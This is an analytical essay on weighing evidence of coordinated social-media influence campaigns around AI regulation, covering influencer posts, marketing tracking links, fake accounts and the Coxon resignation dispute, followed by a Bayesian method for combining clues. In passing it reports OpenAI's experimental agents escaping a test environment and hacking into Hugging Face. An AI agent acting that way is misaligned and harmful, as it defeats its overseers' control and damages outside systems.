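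Model Republic's *Right-wing pundits suddenly hate an AI bill* quotes 13 posts from 12 accounts, published over about 27 hours, from 10:49 on Thursday morning to 2:15 on Friday afternoon. Johnston, who wrote the article, counted the phrases they shared. Eight accounts mentioned winning or losing the "AI race" in some form, seven wrote of stripping Trump of his power, and three named Hakeem Jeffries, the leader of the House Democrats. Two used the exact phrase "Democrats and their Deep State partners". Two also wrote "AI" with a small L instead of a capital I, a hard-to-see error that copying and pasting would preserve.

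Schoch's rule would not have linked any of these accounts, because no two of the quoted posts are identical and the closest in time are four minutes apart. The case for coordination therefore rests on reading the posts by hand, without a null model. Johnston didn't compare them with similar influencers' posts about other bills, or with posts about this bill that didn't fit the pattern.

Some of the shared phrases, such as "AI race", would be weak evidence in such a comparison because people arguing about AI and China use them constantly. Longer matches are more informative. For example, Brad Parscale, a former Trump campaign manager, and an account called Not Jerome Powell both wrote that "House Republicans are being lied to", a match Johnston didn't list. Several posts also made the same factual mistake, saying that Democrats were behind the bill, when Mast and all its co-sponsors were Republicans.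 A shared mistake is more likely than a shared opinion to come from a common source.

The typing error is the best clue of this kind. If one account in 200 would make it by chance, the probability that at least two of the 12 accounts would make it is about one in 600. If one in 50 would make it, the probability rises to about one in 40. The true rate is unknown, and both figures overstate the strength of the evidence, because Johnston could have found some other oddity if this one had been absent. Copying is still by far the most likely explanation. The second account posted almost three hours after the first, so it could have copied from the first account or from a document that both had received.

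Johnston suspected a firm called Influenceable. The Texas Tribune (2023) had reported that the firm recruited young conservatives to promote films and political campaigns without disclosing the business relationship. Johnston linked six of the 12 accounts to the firm's earlier campaigns. Parscale's company is a partner of Influenceable, and two other accounts had disclosed that they were paid to post about a film the firm promoted. Johnston later found that another of the six, Gentry Gevers, had recruited for Influenceable. The remaining links are weaker because they are based on posts promoting films or defending Ken Paxton, the Texas attorney general, which conservatives also wrote without pay.

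Nvidia had the clearest interest in stopping the bill, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, openly opposed it. Johnston got no response from Nvidia, Influenceable or the nine accounts he could reach, but he asked on Friday night and published the article on Saturday, so their silence means little. Laura Loomer, the best-known of the influencers quoted, had already strongly denied taking money for her posts.

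Model Republic concedes that there may have been no paid campaign, and that talking points may simply have circulated among people with similar politics. Some of those points were already public. *Nvidia comes out swinging as Congress weighs limits on China* describes Nvidia's lobbying against an earlier chip proposal, which the company portrayed as left-wing paranoia spread by "A.I. doomers". The posts could therefore have come from people exchanging information or responding to Trump's decision the day before. They could also have been secretly coordinated, and the typing error could have come from either a paid script or a message in a group chat.

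Others soon stated the accusation more confidently than the evidence allowed. On the day the article came out, Mast wrote to Huang on X about "your paid minions", the Daily Caller News Foundation reported. Techdirt's headline, *Right Wing Influencers Caught Copy Pasting Identical Rants Against New AI Regulations*, overstated the similarity, although its article said it wasn't clear who had funded the posts. That article relied on Johnston's findings, so it doesn't count as a second source.

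### Seven posts about a Florida data centre bill

A month later, Johnston reported a similar case in *Another AI bill, another suspiciously coordinated influencer campaign*. Five conservative accounts attacked Florida's House Bill 1007, which would regulate large data centres, in seven posts between Sunday 22 February and the following evening. A committee was due to vote on the bill the next day. Johnston points out that the posts again covered 27 hours. The matching interval is weak evidence of coordination, since it depends on which posts an investigator includes.

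The posts' content is more suggestive. All seven warned of higher taxes, costs or energy bills and told readers or politicians to reject the bill. Six said it would destroy jobs, and six said it went against Trump's agenda. On the Monday, three posts tagged both the speaker of the Florida House and the White House. Two of those, posted nine minutes apart, said the bill "kills high-wage data center jobs" and ended with the same pair of emojis.

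This looks like several people rewriting one set of instructions, but they may, for example, have been responding to the same post. Two of the Sunday posts began "Absolutely spot on" and "Dead right", as if agreeing with someone else. A shared source post could explain why they made the same points in much the same order, but it is less likely to explain why three accounts addressed the same two recipients the next day.

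Johnston again named Influenceable as the most likely organiser, partly because four of the five accounts had promoted *Sound of Freedom*, a film about human trafficking that the firm helped market. The strength of this evidence depends on how many other conservative influencers promoted the film. If 60% of them did, a random group of five would include at least four who had promoted it about a third of the time. Only one account, Ryan Fournier's, appears in both the Florida case and the AI OVERWATCH case.

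Johnston says the funding is unclear and the links to Influenceable are "not a smoking gun". He suspects Nvidia, because data centres buy its chips, but notes that cloud companies, utilities and data centre operators also had an interest in the bill. Knowing which companies would benefit doesn't show which of them, if any, paid.

The committee approved the bill by 24 votes to one. If the posts were meant to stop it there, they failed, whether or not anyone had organised them. The bill still had to pass two more committees and both chambers of the legislature.

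### Urban Legend's tracking links

The third investigation has much better evidence because it relies on links instead of wording. Urban Legend is an influencer marketing company that two former Trump administration staffers launched in 2020. Benton Institute's *Meet the Lobbyist Next Door*, a summary of a WIRED feature, says the company had 700 influencers signed up. In November 2026, Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?*, by Philip Dowdell, connected the company to more than 80 influencers who had promoted articles about AI on X over more than a year.

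An influencer's post contained a shortened link. A reader who clicked on it was usually redirected through an address at mycreator.studio, which recorded the influencer and the campaign, before reaching the article. The redirect took a fraction of a second, so few readers would have noticed it. Dowdell searched for posts whose links passed through mycreator.studio and found over 8,000, most of them unrelated to AI. Counting each promoted web address as one campaign, he found at least two dozen campaigns about AI.

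Two pieces of evidence link the route to Urban Legend. Many of the final addresses contained a tag that gave "urban_legend" as the visitor's source. Links from another web address, which WIRED had identified as one the company used for its campaigns, were also already passing through mycreator.studio in 2021. One influencer who used those links had confirmed to WIRED that they had a contract with Urban Legend.

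A shared link-tracking system is better evidence of coordination than a shared phrase. Two strangers may both write about the "AI race", but they are very unlikely to send their readers through the same marketing company's tracking system. The tracking codes also help distinguish copying from coordination. Someone who copied an influencer's link would pass on that influencer's code, so a researcher can look for accounts that have their own codes.

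The evidence of payment is good but less direct. Under an archived agreement from December 2023, Urban Legend pays its creators for "conversions", which can be clicks, sign-ups or donations. One influencer who had shared over a hundred of the tracked links also invited followers to become paid influencers through the company. Most of the 80 therefore probably had a financial arrangement with Urban Legend. The evidence doesn't show how much any of them earned from a particular post, or that they disagreed with what they were promoting. Urban Legend declined to comment.

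Some of the articles may have been paid for too. Four of the five from a site called Trending Politics carried a "Sponsored" or "Sponsored Plus" label. Another site, Upward News, sells editorial advertisements and ran an unsigned article praising the sale of Nvidia's chips to China. Urban Legend's first link to that article appeared within two and a half hours of publication. None of the sites responded to Dowdell.

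Most of the campaigns either called Anthropic and OpenAI "woke" or supported the Trump administration's position on China and chips. Several helped Nvidia, for example by promoting its letter on open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. But three of the promoted articles urged caution about AI or favoured safety measures. Urban Legend works for clients with conflicting aims, so the tracking links identify the marketing company but don't show which side hired it. Dowdell reported the three articles even though they complicate a story about industry influence, which counts in his favour.

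One post did name a client, Build American AI, and disclosed that it was an advertisement. The group doesn't reveal its donors and has ties to OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. Other campaigns promoted articles by an adviser to Innovation Council Action, a group linked to David Sacks. That connection is weaker because a client can pay to promote an article without involving the author's employer.

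### How much each clue proves

The table ranks the clues from these investigations, starting with the strongest.

| Clue | Where it appeared | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| A disclosed advertisement that mentions a group | One Urban Legend post | Someone paid for the post, and the group was probably the client | Who funded the group, and who paid for the other campaigns |
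| Tracking links from one company | Urban Legend | The accounts used the same marketing company | The client, and what each influencer earned |
| A rare typing error | Two AI OVERWATCH posts | One account copied the other, or both copied the same text | Who wrote the text, and whether anyone paid |
| Long shared phrases, or the same points and recipients | Both bills | The posts probably had a common source | Whether it was a public post, a private chat or a paid script |
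| Earlier work with a marketing company | Both bills | Some accounts accept paid work | Whether they did so this time |
| Posts within about a day of each other | Both bills | Something prompted them at the same time | Whether it was the news or an instruction |
| A company that would benefit | All three cases | The company had a motive | Whether it did anything |

Several weak clues can look stronger together than they are, because they may all have the same cause. For example, one widely read post could lead a dozen people to write about the same bill, on the same day, with the same phrases. Counting those three similarities as independent evidence would exaggerate the case for a hidden campaign.

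By this ranking, the evidence that a company organised the Urban Legend campaigns is strong. The AI OVERWATCH posts very probably involved copying, and the Florida posts probably had a common source, but the evidence does not establish that anyone was paid in either case. It does not show that Nvidia paid in any of the three cases.

### Finding the client

Investigators can detect a campaign and still be far from identifying its client, as another investigation illustrates. In November 2026, Model Republic's *Hundreds of fake accounts defended Jensen Huang and attacked lawmakers* described over 400 accounts on X, Bluesky and Reddit that appeared to be fake. Their personas included day traders and a nurse's aide. Since November 2025 they had posted thousands of times in support of Nvidia's position, mainly on export controls, and had insulted members of Congress from both parties. After an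 unfavourable newspaper report about Huang, six of the accounts defended him in nearly the same words.

This case is much closer to the campaigns on which Schoch and his colleagues tested their method. Johnston traced the accounts to an Israeli influence operation that says it has gone out of business. The accounts also supported one side in Sudan's civil war, which suggests the operation served several clients. Nvidia told The Midas Project that it had recently learned of the accounts and had tried to find their source without success. Nvidia and anyone else who wanted fewer limits on chip sales benefited from the posts, and any of them could have been the client.

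Posts alone seldom show who paid for them. The best evidence would be contracts, invoices, the instructions that influencers received, or testimony from people who were paid. Reporters sometimes obtain such evidence. IBTimes UK's *Influencers Reportedly Being Paid to Frame Chinese AI as a Threat* summarises an investigation in which WIRED linked Build American AI to a campaign that paid influencers to promote American AI and warn about China's.

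Bensinger and Thompson (2026) reported in the New York Times article *An Army of Paid Creators Is Carpeting the Web With Political Content* that one campaign that year had also paid ordinary people to call for tighter regulation of AI. Their main example was a progressive group that paid more than 100 creators up to $30 a post for videos about the cost of living. One creator posed as a struggling young man near Dallas, and one of his videos got nearly three million views. He later admitted in another video that all of it was paid for and that he didn't live in Texas. He then deleted the admission, so researchers who rely on this kind of evidence need to save it as soon as they find it.

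## The Coxon resignation and the rival claims of a campaign

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic and warned on X that the company and its rival OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". His post had more than 100 million views within days. Critics soon accused effective altruists of organising the alarm that followed, and The Midas Project accused the AI industry of organising the criticism. Both accusations mix public records with guesswork, and the first also relies on unnamed sources.

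### From the July letter to the September attacks

Alarm about AI was already growing when Coxon resigned. On 21 July, OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, disclosed that OpenAI's experimental AI agents had escaped from a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face. Two days later Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nate Moran, a Republican who had taken an early interest in AI safety, introduced a bill to require a "kill switch" for AI systems.

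On 28 July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), warning that AI might soon automate AI research and improve faster than people could understand or control. The letter asked the US government to support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace" that work, but it did not ask anyone to slow down yet. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Willison, a software developer who blogs about AI, soon reported a total of 1,324 signatories.

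Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter, which made some people suspicious of it. The Next Web's *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (2026) quotes Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, who pointed out that the companies "could just stop". Other critics thought the biggest companies wanted rules that would keep out competitors. Critics were therefore already alleging hidden motives behind the letter in July, but they attributed those motives to the companies themselves.

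Coxon spent three years at OpenAI working on pretraining, the stage that gives a model most of its abilities, before moving to Anthropic that summer. He left two months before his shares were due to vest, and wrote that his warning was "not a marketing stunt". Stanciuc (2026) reported the next day, in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, had replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet for controlling superintelligent systems. Hubinger put the chance of human extinction within ten years at more than 10%. Two other Anthropic safety researchers, Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, also supported Coxon's account.

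Politicians reacted within about 48 hours. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the Republican senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell" and that Bernie Sanders was working on a bill to pause AI development. In Britain, a former Treasury minister called for a treaty on superintelligence. Amodei then published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", and White reports in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* that other major developers backed his call.

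The Trump administration replied by attacking both the warnings and effective altruism. On Monday 14 September, Trump told Nvidia's Jensen Huang that "the whole thing is a hoax". The Defense Department posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" on X, and Emil Michael, one of its under secretaries, told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from a "pretty dystopian" ideology. Scribner (2026), in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*, adds that David Sacks, a former AI czar who still advised Trump, blamed groups linked to effective altruism for promoting rules that could handicap America and called them the "Doomer Industrial Complex", the phrase he had used ten months earlier.

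Forlini (2026), in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, attributes the attacks to the administration's fears of falling behind China and of a drop in AI share prices. The movement was also an easy target for a Republican president, because a 2024 survey found that about 70% of effective altruists lean left. There was little sign that the attacks had calmed the public, if that was their aim. A Politico poll found that 63% of Americans thought AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity.

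### The Stanford Review's chain of connections

Nobody disputes that the July letter was coordinated. Its website disclosed "organizational support from two independent nonprofits", Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, and The Decoder reported that both groups helped organise it. Encode is the youth group that co-sponsored California's AI safety bills.

Justin Wang (2026) made a much bigger claim in the Stanford Review, a student newspaper, on 29 October. His article, *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, described a "premeditated effort" by effective altruists to win support for a government-imposed slowdown. He wrote that they used the Hugging Face incident, the letter and Coxon's resignation to gain influence over the debate.

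Much of Wang's evidence concerns jobs, donations and funders. Page Hedley, one of Guidelight's leaders, has had an EA Forum account since 2015 and spoke at an effective altruism conference in 2016. He was a director at Longview Philanthropy from 2024 to 2025, and he advises the Forecasting Research Institute, which gets most of its money from Coefficient Giving. Encode's supporters include the Survival and Flourishing Fund. These facts are good evidence that Hedley has long been close to the movement and that Encode shares a funder with much of the field.

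Two other links that Wang cites are weaker than they look. He notes that Longview received $17.9 million from the FTX Future Fund, but the fund collapsed more than a year before Hedley started working at Longview. He also notes that Guidelight's other leader, Steven Adler, once worked at the Roots of Progress Institute, but that organisation promotes technological progress, which makes it an unlikely source of a push for a slowdown.

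Wang also connects Adler to Anthropic through a donation. In April, Adler gave money to the Jobs and Democracy PAC, which gets most of its funding from Public First. Public First gets most of its funding from Anthropic. But because Adler gave money rather than received it, the donation shows at most that he and Anthropic supported the same cause.

Wang treats the members of Congress similarly. Anthropic ranks second among contributors to Lieu's campaign and first for Jay Obernolte, a Republican who introduced an AI bill on the same day. Companies can't legally give to federal candidates, so these totals come from employees and political action committees. Because Lieu and Obernolte led the House's AI task force in 2024, it is unsurprising that an AI company's staff would support them and that they would introduce AI bills after a serious incident.

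A chain like this is easy to find for almost anyone. Peter Thiel co-founded the Stanford Review, and he funded the rationalist community for years, according to Huxiu's *研究员辞职警告AI可能毁灭人类 背后理性主义亚文化浮出水面* (2026), a Chinese translation of a critical essay by Ian Duncan. That connects the newspaper to Eliezer Yudkowsky in two steps. The connection is not evidence of the newspaper's opinions, and Thiel has since compared AI safety advocates to a legion of the Antichrist.

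The dates also give little support to Wang's case. Organisers would have struggled to agree a text and collect more than 1,100 signatures in the seven days after the Hugging Face disclosure, so they had probably started earlier. Anthropic had already called in June for a verifiable way to pause. The letter was therefore probably planned in advance, as open letters usually are, but an early start makes it less likely that the organisers invented it to exploit the incident. Wang also wrote that the signatories called on the government to slow AI development, but they had asked for the means to slow it later.

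### Coxon's past and his publicity

AI researcher Ben Goertzel argued in September that Coxon was not simply a programmer who was frightened by his own work. Goertzel has spent decades trying to build human-level AI and strongly disagrees with the people who want to slow it down. *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (Goertzel, 2026) reports that Coxon was a fellow in 2021 at Newspeak House, a London "college of political technology" that has reportedly taken money from two effective altruist funds. It also reports that Coxon received $20,159 in 2022 from a scholarship programme run by Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna.

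The figure comes from the Capital Research Center, a conservative group that studies non-profits. Goertzel calls it "online gossip at this point", because the records of individual recipients no longer seem to be public. Even if the figure is wrong, the scholarship would suggest that Coxon was interested in the long-term future before he joined OpenAI.

Goertzel then infers that Coxon took jobs at AI companies to change them from inside and timed his exit for maximum effect. He notes that 80,000 Hours has long advised people to take such jobs. That advice makes the story more plausible, but many people who follow it never resign in public, and others take the same jobs because the work is interesting and pays well. Coxon also spent three years making models more capable, which would be a strange way to prepare a media campaign against them. The inference about timing is especially weak because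 he lost shares by leaving when he did.

The most serious allegation came from Pirate Wires, a technology news outlet whose founder, Mike Solana, has long worked for Thiel's venture capital firm. On 24 September, its article *Former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon became a media superstar after going public* (2026) reported, citing unnamed sources, that DEY., a public relations firm with many prominent clients in AI safety, was booking Coxon's interviews. Coxon had insisted that he wasn't working with any third-party organisations.

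These accounts conflict only if DEY. was already helping Coxon when he issued his denial. Someone whose post gets 100 million views will receive far more interview requests than one person can handle, so hiring a firm at that point would be normal, but hiring it a month before the resignation would be evidence of a planned launch. A dated contract or the first email between Coxon and DEY. would show which happened.

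One source, whom Pirate Wires described as having direct knowledge, said that DEY. had booked interviews in advance for Nate Soares, the head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, to overlap with Coxon's announcement. If that is accurate, somebody at DEY. knew about the announcement beforehand. But Soares gives a lot of interviews, and the source could have mistaken a coincidence for a plan. If he had interviews booked in one week out of three, an unrelated news story would have a one-in-three chance of falling in the same week as some of them. An email about arranging Soares's interviews that mentioned Coxon would be much better evidence of a plan than the overlap.

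The early amplifiers haven't yet provided a better case for a campaign. Hubinger replied within hours, and his support plainly made the post more newsworthy because he still worked at Anthropic, which Coxon had just denounced. He may have known about the resignation beforehand, but colleagues often do. A more useful test would be to list the accounts that shared Coxon's post in its first hour and check how many had also shared earlier warnings. If the same people always share such posts, their speed in September is weak evidence of a campaign around his.

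### Why a planned launch can be sincere

If the Pirate Wires report is entirely true, Coxon's denial was misleading at best, and readers have good reason to trust him less about his own dealings. But they still can't conclude that his warning was insincere.

People plan how to announce things they care about. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 so he could speak freely about AI, and chose to explain his decision in the New York Times. If anything, a person who believes everyone's life is at risk has more reason than most to think about timing and publicity. Coxon also gave up shares, which is some evidence of sincerity, though he may have expected to gain attention or a new career. Goertzel, who thinks the episode was well-orchestrated media manipulation, concedes that Coxon's fear "seems heartfelt".

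Coxon's past does affect how much outsiders can learn from his resignation. Many readers probably took him for an insider who changed his mind because the work frightened him. If he already feared catastrophe in 2022, his resignation is weaker evidence about what he saw at OpenAI and Anthropic, because he might have reached the same conclusion without working at either. Hubinger's agreement also adds less than it seems to if he formed his views from much the same reading. But when he said Anthropic lacked a plan, he was describing his own employer and was in a position to know, and his reading has little to do with whether the statement is true.

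The people attacking AI safety can be just as sincere. Sacks was making his accusation long before Coxon resigned, and he might fully believe it while benefiting from lighter regulation.

### Model Republic's study of the backlash

Tyler Johnston, whose investigations of influencers appear in the previous section, made the opposite accusation on 25 September. In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (Johnston, 2026), he argued that people linked to the AI industry and its political groups were responsible for much of the criticism. He has an interest in this conclusion because he heads The Midas Project, which campaigns on the safety side.

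Johnston used keyword searches and AI tools to collect over 10,000 posts on X and identify dozens of accounts spreading the attacks. He sorted the posts into nine lines of attack. These included calling effective altruism a "doomer cult", linking AI safety to the "woke left", criticising the testing organisation METR, and arguing that existing liability laws make new regulation unnecessary. All nine had circulated before, and each became much more common right after the resignation.

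Many of the most active accounts were connected to a fairly small set of organisations. Johnston names the super PAC Leading the Future, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which funds some of the political advocacy, and the groups Innovation Council Action and Alliance for the Future. He also names the White House and the *All-In* podcast, which has ties to the administration. Some of these links are easy to verify because the accounts belong to the organisations themselves, but he describes a handful of other commentators' ties to the industry as uncertain.

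Johnston also reports evidence that doesn't fit an industry campaign. Brian Roemmele and Mike Adams, who posted heavily, have no known industry ties. A few critics were on the left, including Jim Stewartson, who dismisses fears about AI as industry hype, which would be a strange message for AI companies to pay for. Johnston accepts that safety groups are well funded and deserve scepticism too, and says the accusation of a campaign "fits the accusers just as much" as their targets.

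The main weakness is that he chose accounts because they had joined the attack. Suppose 500 accounts regularly discuss AI policy, 100 of them with industry ties, and a fifth of each group joins in. That gives 20 attackers with ties and 80 without. If the researcher then studies the 30 attackers who post most, all 20 with ties could easily be among them, because discussing AI policy is part of their job. Two-thirds of the sample would then have industry ties, even though people with ties were no more likely than anyone else to join.

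To avoid this, a researcher could list everyone who posted regularly about AI policy in August, before the resignation, and have someone who has not seen their September posts record their ties. If 40% of the accounts with industry ties joined the attack and only 10% of the others did, there would clearly be a link between industry ties and joining. This would still not prove coordination, because the accounts might have been following instructions or simply defending their own industry, as people tend to do.

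The keywords cause a similar problem because they search only for attacks on effective altruism. A matching search for posts praising Coxon would probably show the same jump in the same week, with employees of safety groups among the most active posters. Without that second search, Johnston's graph can't show whether the backlash was more organised than the alarm.

The table uses the same three labels for both accusations. "Documented" means the claim is based on a public record or statement that others can check.

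| Accusation | Claim | Status | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Against safety groups | Two non-profits helped to organise the July letter | Documented, and disclosed at the time | Who first proposed it |
| Against safety groups | Hedley and Encode have ties to effective altruist organisations | Documented | Whether any funder asked for the letter |
| Against safety groups | Coxon held a Good Ventures scholarship | Documented only at second hand | The exact sum, and what he believed then |
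| Against safety groups | DEY. booked Coxon's interviews | Reported by unnamed sources | Whether it began before he resigned |
| Against safety groups | DEY. booked Soares to coincide with the resignation | Reported by one unnamed source | Whether the overlap was intended |
| Against safety groups | One plan connected the incident, the letter and the resignation | Inferred | Who made the plan, and when |
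| Against the industry | Attacks on AI safety rose after 8 September | Documented | Whether they rose faster than other posts about AI |
| Against the industry | Industry groups and the White House joined in | Documented | Whether they consulted one another |
| Against the industry | Someone may have planted critical tabloid stories | Inferred | Who supplied the stories |
| Against the industry | The attacks were one coordinated campaign | Inferred | Who directed it |

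### What a huge news event would do anyway

A post with 100 million views gives everyone interested in AI a reason to write about it on the same day. This would produce sudden bursts of both alarm and criticism even if nobody on either side had spoken to anyone else.

Earlier resignations help test whether the safety movement's network explains Coxon's audience. Jan Leike's similar post on leaving OpenAI in May 2024 got 6.1 million views. Mrinank Sharma, who left Anthropic in February 2026 warning that "the world is in peril", got about one million in 48 hours. Coxon's 100 million is about 16 times Leike's total and 100 times Sharma's. The forums, funders and sympathetic colleagues existed all three times, so they can't explain most of the difference by themselves.

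Much else had changed by September. Lichtenberg points to public anger about data centres, which polls show became a majority view only in February and March 2026. By September, 77% of respondents to a Reuters/Ipsos survey were worried about rising electricity bills. The Hugging Face incident had also given people an example of an AI system escaping control. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described support for slowing AI as having reached "a historic tipping point" in late July, almost six weeks before Coxon posted. Lambert (2026), in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, suggests that earlier warnings had less effect because the public was less receptive than it was by September. He thinks Coxon had no idea what would happen.

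Luck probably mattered too. Lichtenberg describes research on information cascades, in which people copy a belief or action because many others already seem to have adopted it. A small early advantage, such as promotion by an algorithm, can decide which of several nearly identical warnings becomes widely read. True warnings can spread this way as easily as false ones, so the size of Coxon's audience isn't a reason to believe or doubt him.

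None of this rules out a planned launch. A public relations firm might have noticed that the public was ready and helped Coxon take advantage of that. But a firm can book television interviews much more easily than it can produce 100 million views, and the views came first. If DEY. did work for Coxon, it probably affected how long the story lasted and who appeared alongside him more than whether the story spread widely.

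The backlash looks similar when tested this way. Suppose a group of accounts normally publishes 1,000 posts about AI a day, 100 of which attack the safety movement. After the resignation, it publishes 6,000 a day, 600 of which are attacks. A graph of the attacks alone would show a sixfold rise, but their share would still be 10%. Johnston's graphs show how often the attacks appeared. Dividing the number of attacks by the accounts' total posts about AI would show whether the accounts had shifted toward attacking the movement or were simply posting more.

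The nine lines of attack also had public explanations. Johnston himself thinks Amodei's essay probably prompted the criticism of METR. Critics could have used the word "doomers" without new instructions, since The Philadelphia Inquirer had reported in April that super PACs backed by Meta, OpenAI and allies of Trump were using it and claiming that safety advocates wanted rules to favour Anthropic. Anthropic answered that all AI companies, including itself, need more scrutiny.

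Some of the backlash was clearly coordinated, as government messaging ordinarily is. The White House shared a Pentagon post in the same week that the president called AI fears a hoax, which is reason enough to suspect a common message without algorithmic analysis. A political group that directs its own staff to post is also coordinating, and its donors pay it to do so. Johnston also claims that the administration, the companies and the independent commentators were working together, but that is unproven.

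The most useful evidence on both accusations would date from before 8 September. Almost anything people did afterwards could have been a reaction to the news, but that wouldn't explain an interview arranged around the resignation before it happened, or talking points about Coxon written before he was publicly known. The report about Soares is the only evidence of this kind on either side, and it comes from one unnamed person.

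### Disagreements within the supposed bloc

Effective altruists, safety groups and Anthropic often quarrel, which weakens Wang's account because it depends on them acting almost as a single bloc. Soares, whom Pirate Wires connects with Coxon's launch, publicly criticised the July letter for "softpedaling" the danger. Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces his complaints clause by clause in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. Soares objected even to the phrase "to realize AI's potential", because he thinks wiping people out is part of that potential. Mowshowitz, who supported the letter, replied that its vagueness was deliberate and allowed people with different beliefs to sign.

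The signatories held different beliefs. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI signed but hoped the new tools wouldn't become excessive. Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy in Trump's White House before joining OpenAI, signed because he thought it negligent to have no plan, but said he didn't know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary. Leo Gao, also of OpenAI, wrote that people must coordinate to slow the race if they are to survive. Meta's chief scientist signed on the same day his boss, Mark Zuckerberg, complained that rival laboratories' talk was "overwhelmingly filled with doom".

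Support also varied by company. By the evening of 28 July, 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed, compared with 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind, according to a count quoted by Mowshowitz and based on LinkedIn's staff numbers. This fits Anthropic's reputation for attracting people who worry about AI. Still, about nine in ten of its employees hadn't signed the letter, although their chief executive had signed it and the company had endorsed it. Some of them may not have seen it in time.

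Elon Musk is hard to place in either camp. According to Huxiu, he dismissed Coxon's warning as a "psy-op" (psychological operation). Johnston later listed him with Amodei and Sam Altman among the company leaders who had endorsed developing ways to pace AI.

Coxon's resignation is some evidence against the idea of a single bloc. He accused Anthropic of gambling with people's lives, but The Philadelphia Inquirer counts two early Anthropic investors, Moskovitz and Tallinn, among the AI safety movement's most influential donors. A donor who directed the whole movement would have had little reason to choose that message. Critics could reply that stricter rules might still favour Anthropic over its rivals, so this evidence isn't conclusive.

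Together, these disagreements are good evidence against the idea that anyone directed the whole movement, but much weaker evidence against coordination by a small group. Coxon, Soares and a public relations firm could have planned a week of interviews without asking the rest of the movement.

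## Weighing coordination against other explanations

The accusations that followed Jacob Coxon's resignation rest on clues that vary widely in strength, from an old scholarship to one unnamed person's account of pre-booked interviews. The accusers mostly listed these clues without saying how strong each one was. Probability theory has a simple rule for combining them. Applying it reveals when someone has counted the same evidence twice, though it can't make up for evidence that nobody has found.

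### Updating the odds

The rule is a form of Bayes' theorem:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Odds are the chance that a claim is true divided by the chance that it is false. The probability equals the odds divided by one plus the odds, so odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25, mean a probability of 20%. The prior odds are the odds before the new evidence, and the posterior odds are the odds after it. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false.

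In an example with invented numbers, two accounts on X attack the same bill, and an investigator puts the odds that their owners had a private arrangement at 1 to 4. The investigator then learns that both owners have taken money from the same funder. If 60% of pairs with an arrangement share a funder, and 40% of pairs without one do too, this evidence multiplies the odds by only 1.5.

The investigator then notices that both posts contain the same rare typing error, as two of the posts about the AI OVERWATCH Act did. Suppose a shared error like this would occur 30% of the time with an arrangement and 0.3% of the time without one. The ratio is 100, and the claim now looks almost certain. But if both owners could have pasted the error from a public post, the match might occur 10% of the time without an arrangement, and the ratio falls to 3.

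| Evidence | If they had an arrangement | If they didn't | Ratio | Odds afterwards | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | – | – | – | 0.25 | 20% |
| Shared funder | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.5 | 0.375 | 27% |
| Shared funder, then the typing error | 0.3 | 0.003 | 100 | 37.5 | 97% |
| The same, if both could have copied a public post | 0.3 | 0.1 | 3 | 1.125 | 53% |

The investigator often doesn't know whether such a post exists. If there is a one in ten chance that it does, the probability of the error without an arrangement is 0.9 × 0.003 + 0.1 × 0.1, or about 0.013, and the probability of the claim is 90%. Spending an afternoon looking for the post would do far more to settle the question than finding a second shared funder.

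The answer also depends on the starting odds. Someone who began at 1 to 99, because most people who criticise the same bill have never been in touch, would put the probability of an arrangement at only 60% after considering the shared funder and the typing error. Hardly anybody knows how often such pairs have an arrangement, so two careful people can give every clue the same weight and still reach different answers. An investigator who publishes the ratios at least lets readers apply them to their own starting odds.

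The claim being tested also has to stay the same throughout. A shared typing error may be 100 times more probable if two people had an arrangement than if they had none, but no more probable if a company paid them than if a friend asked them a favour.

### One funding tie counted three times

Suppose the investigator records the shared funder three times: once from the grant database, once because an employee of the funder advises both recipients, and once because both recipients thank the funder on their websites. Multiplying by 1.5 three times raises the odds from 0.25 to 0.84, a probability of 46%. The correct probability, from counting the funder once, is about 27%. Ten such entries would give 94%.

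The remedy is to ask how probable each new item is once the earlier ones are known:

ratio for B = P(B if the claim is true, given A) ÷ P(B if the claim is false, given A)

If the funder sends an adviser to nearly every organisation it supports, anyone who knows about the grant already expects the adviser. The likelihood ratio for the adviser is therefore about 1, so the adviser's presence adds almost no evidence of coordination beyond the grant itself.

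People defending themselves can make the opposite mistake, using one innocent explanation to dismiss clues it doesn't explain. A shared funder can explain why two groups work on the same subject, but not why they make the same typing error. Denials need the same scrutiny as accusations, so a statement that one spokesperson wrote and five organisations repeated should count as one denial.

### Four tests for a piece of evidence

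Process tracing, the method used earlier on RAND and Biden's executive order, has four tests for the strength of evidence, described by the political scientist Stephen Van Evera. They differ in how probable the evidence is if the claim is true and if it is false. The numbers in this table are again invented.

| Test | Chance of finding the evidence if the claim is true | If it is false | Ratio if found | Ratio if not found |
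|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | 60% | 40% | 1.5 | 0.67 |
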